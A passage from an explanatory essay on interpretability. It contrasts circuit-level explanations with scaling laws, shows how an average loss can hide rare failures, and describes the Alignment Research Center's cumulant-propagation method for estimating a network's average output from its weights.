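Modular addition comes close to meeting this condition, but the Fourier circuit still isn't enough to predict when a network will generalise, or that reducing the output scale would almost eliminate the delay in generalisation.

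The circuit-level explanation of arithmetic in Llama3-8B has a different gap, because knowing which types of rule the neurons follow doesn't predict which calculations the model gets wrong. Adding the strength of every neuron's contribution would amount to running the network, so the predictions would be right every time but wouldn't show what makes some calculations harder than others.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that details don't matter because a law holds regardless of them. The commenter who wanted a theory of data pointed out that almost any substance can behave like a gas, while the strength at which a solid breaks can depend on flaws in the particular sample. If a chain has 99 links that can each hold 1,000 kilograms and one that can hold only 100, the average strength of its links is 991 kilograms, within 1 per cent of the average for a chain with no weak link, but the chain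 will break under any load above 100 kilograms.

An average loss can hide a rare failure in the same way. If a model behaves badly on one token in a million, and this raises the loss on that token by 5, the mean loss rises by 0.000005, which is too small a change for any scaling law to detect. The law can therefore predict the mean loss correctly without helping to find the behaviour.

The kind of argument Batterman and Rice describe shows that a detail is irrelevant to one particular behaviour, but the detail may still be relevant to another. For example, a transformer's depth matters little for its loss at a fixed number of parameters, but it limits which procedures the transformer can carry out. For the same reason, it is unfair to criticise a macroscopic account for omitting details that are irrelevant to the behaviour it describes. An engineer who wants to forecast the loss of a larger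 model doesn't need a scaling law that mentions circuits.

### Estimating an average output from the weights

Some research fits neither tradition. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, wants to calculate a network's average output from its weights, without running it on any inputs. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The error shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of inputs, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs.

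Calculating a ReLU neuron's average output can avoid the need for many samples. If the neuron's total input follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 100 random inputs is typically off by about 0.06, and reducing that error to 0.001 takes about 340,000 inputs.

Later layers are harder because their inputs are sums of many ReLU outputs, and these sums are correlated and not exactly normal. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) applies cumulant propagation to networks made of layers of ordinary neurons. Cumulants are statistics that describe a distribution. The first two are its mean and variance, and the higher-order ones measure how far it departs from a normal distribution. The method calculates how the weights change these statistics from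 layer to layer. In wide networks with random weights, it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of arithmetic.

The calculation uses every weight of one network, as a circuit researcher might, but it doesn't identify any features or circuits. It produces an aggregate quantity, but for that network rather than a whole class of networks. The researchers still call the method mechanistic because it analyses how the network transforms its inputs.

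Some researchers conjecture that a mechanistic method can match or beat any other way of estimating a quantity, including sampling. *Low probability estimation*, a talk about this research, presents the idea as a possible formal definition of mechanistic interpretability. Researchers could then judge an explanation by how accurately it predicts the network's outputs for a given amount of computation, regardless of how easy it is to read. A mechanistic method would be particularly useful for rare behaviours. If a model fails on one input in a billion, a million random inputs have only a 0.1 per cent chance of including a failure.

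So far, the evidence comes mainly from untrained networks. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the extension to trained networks still to be done. The center's *Competing with sampling* describes progress on trained two-layer networks. Trained networks are harder to analyze because their weights are no longer independent random numbers, so statistical simplifications that work at the start of training may fail.

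The conjecture also allows the method to use the history of training, or of whatever other process selected the weights, as well as the weights themselves. If estimates for trained networks need that history, a description of the trained network's parts won't be enough even to predict its average output efficiently. If the conjecture is false, researchers can estimate some quantities best by running the network and counting the results.
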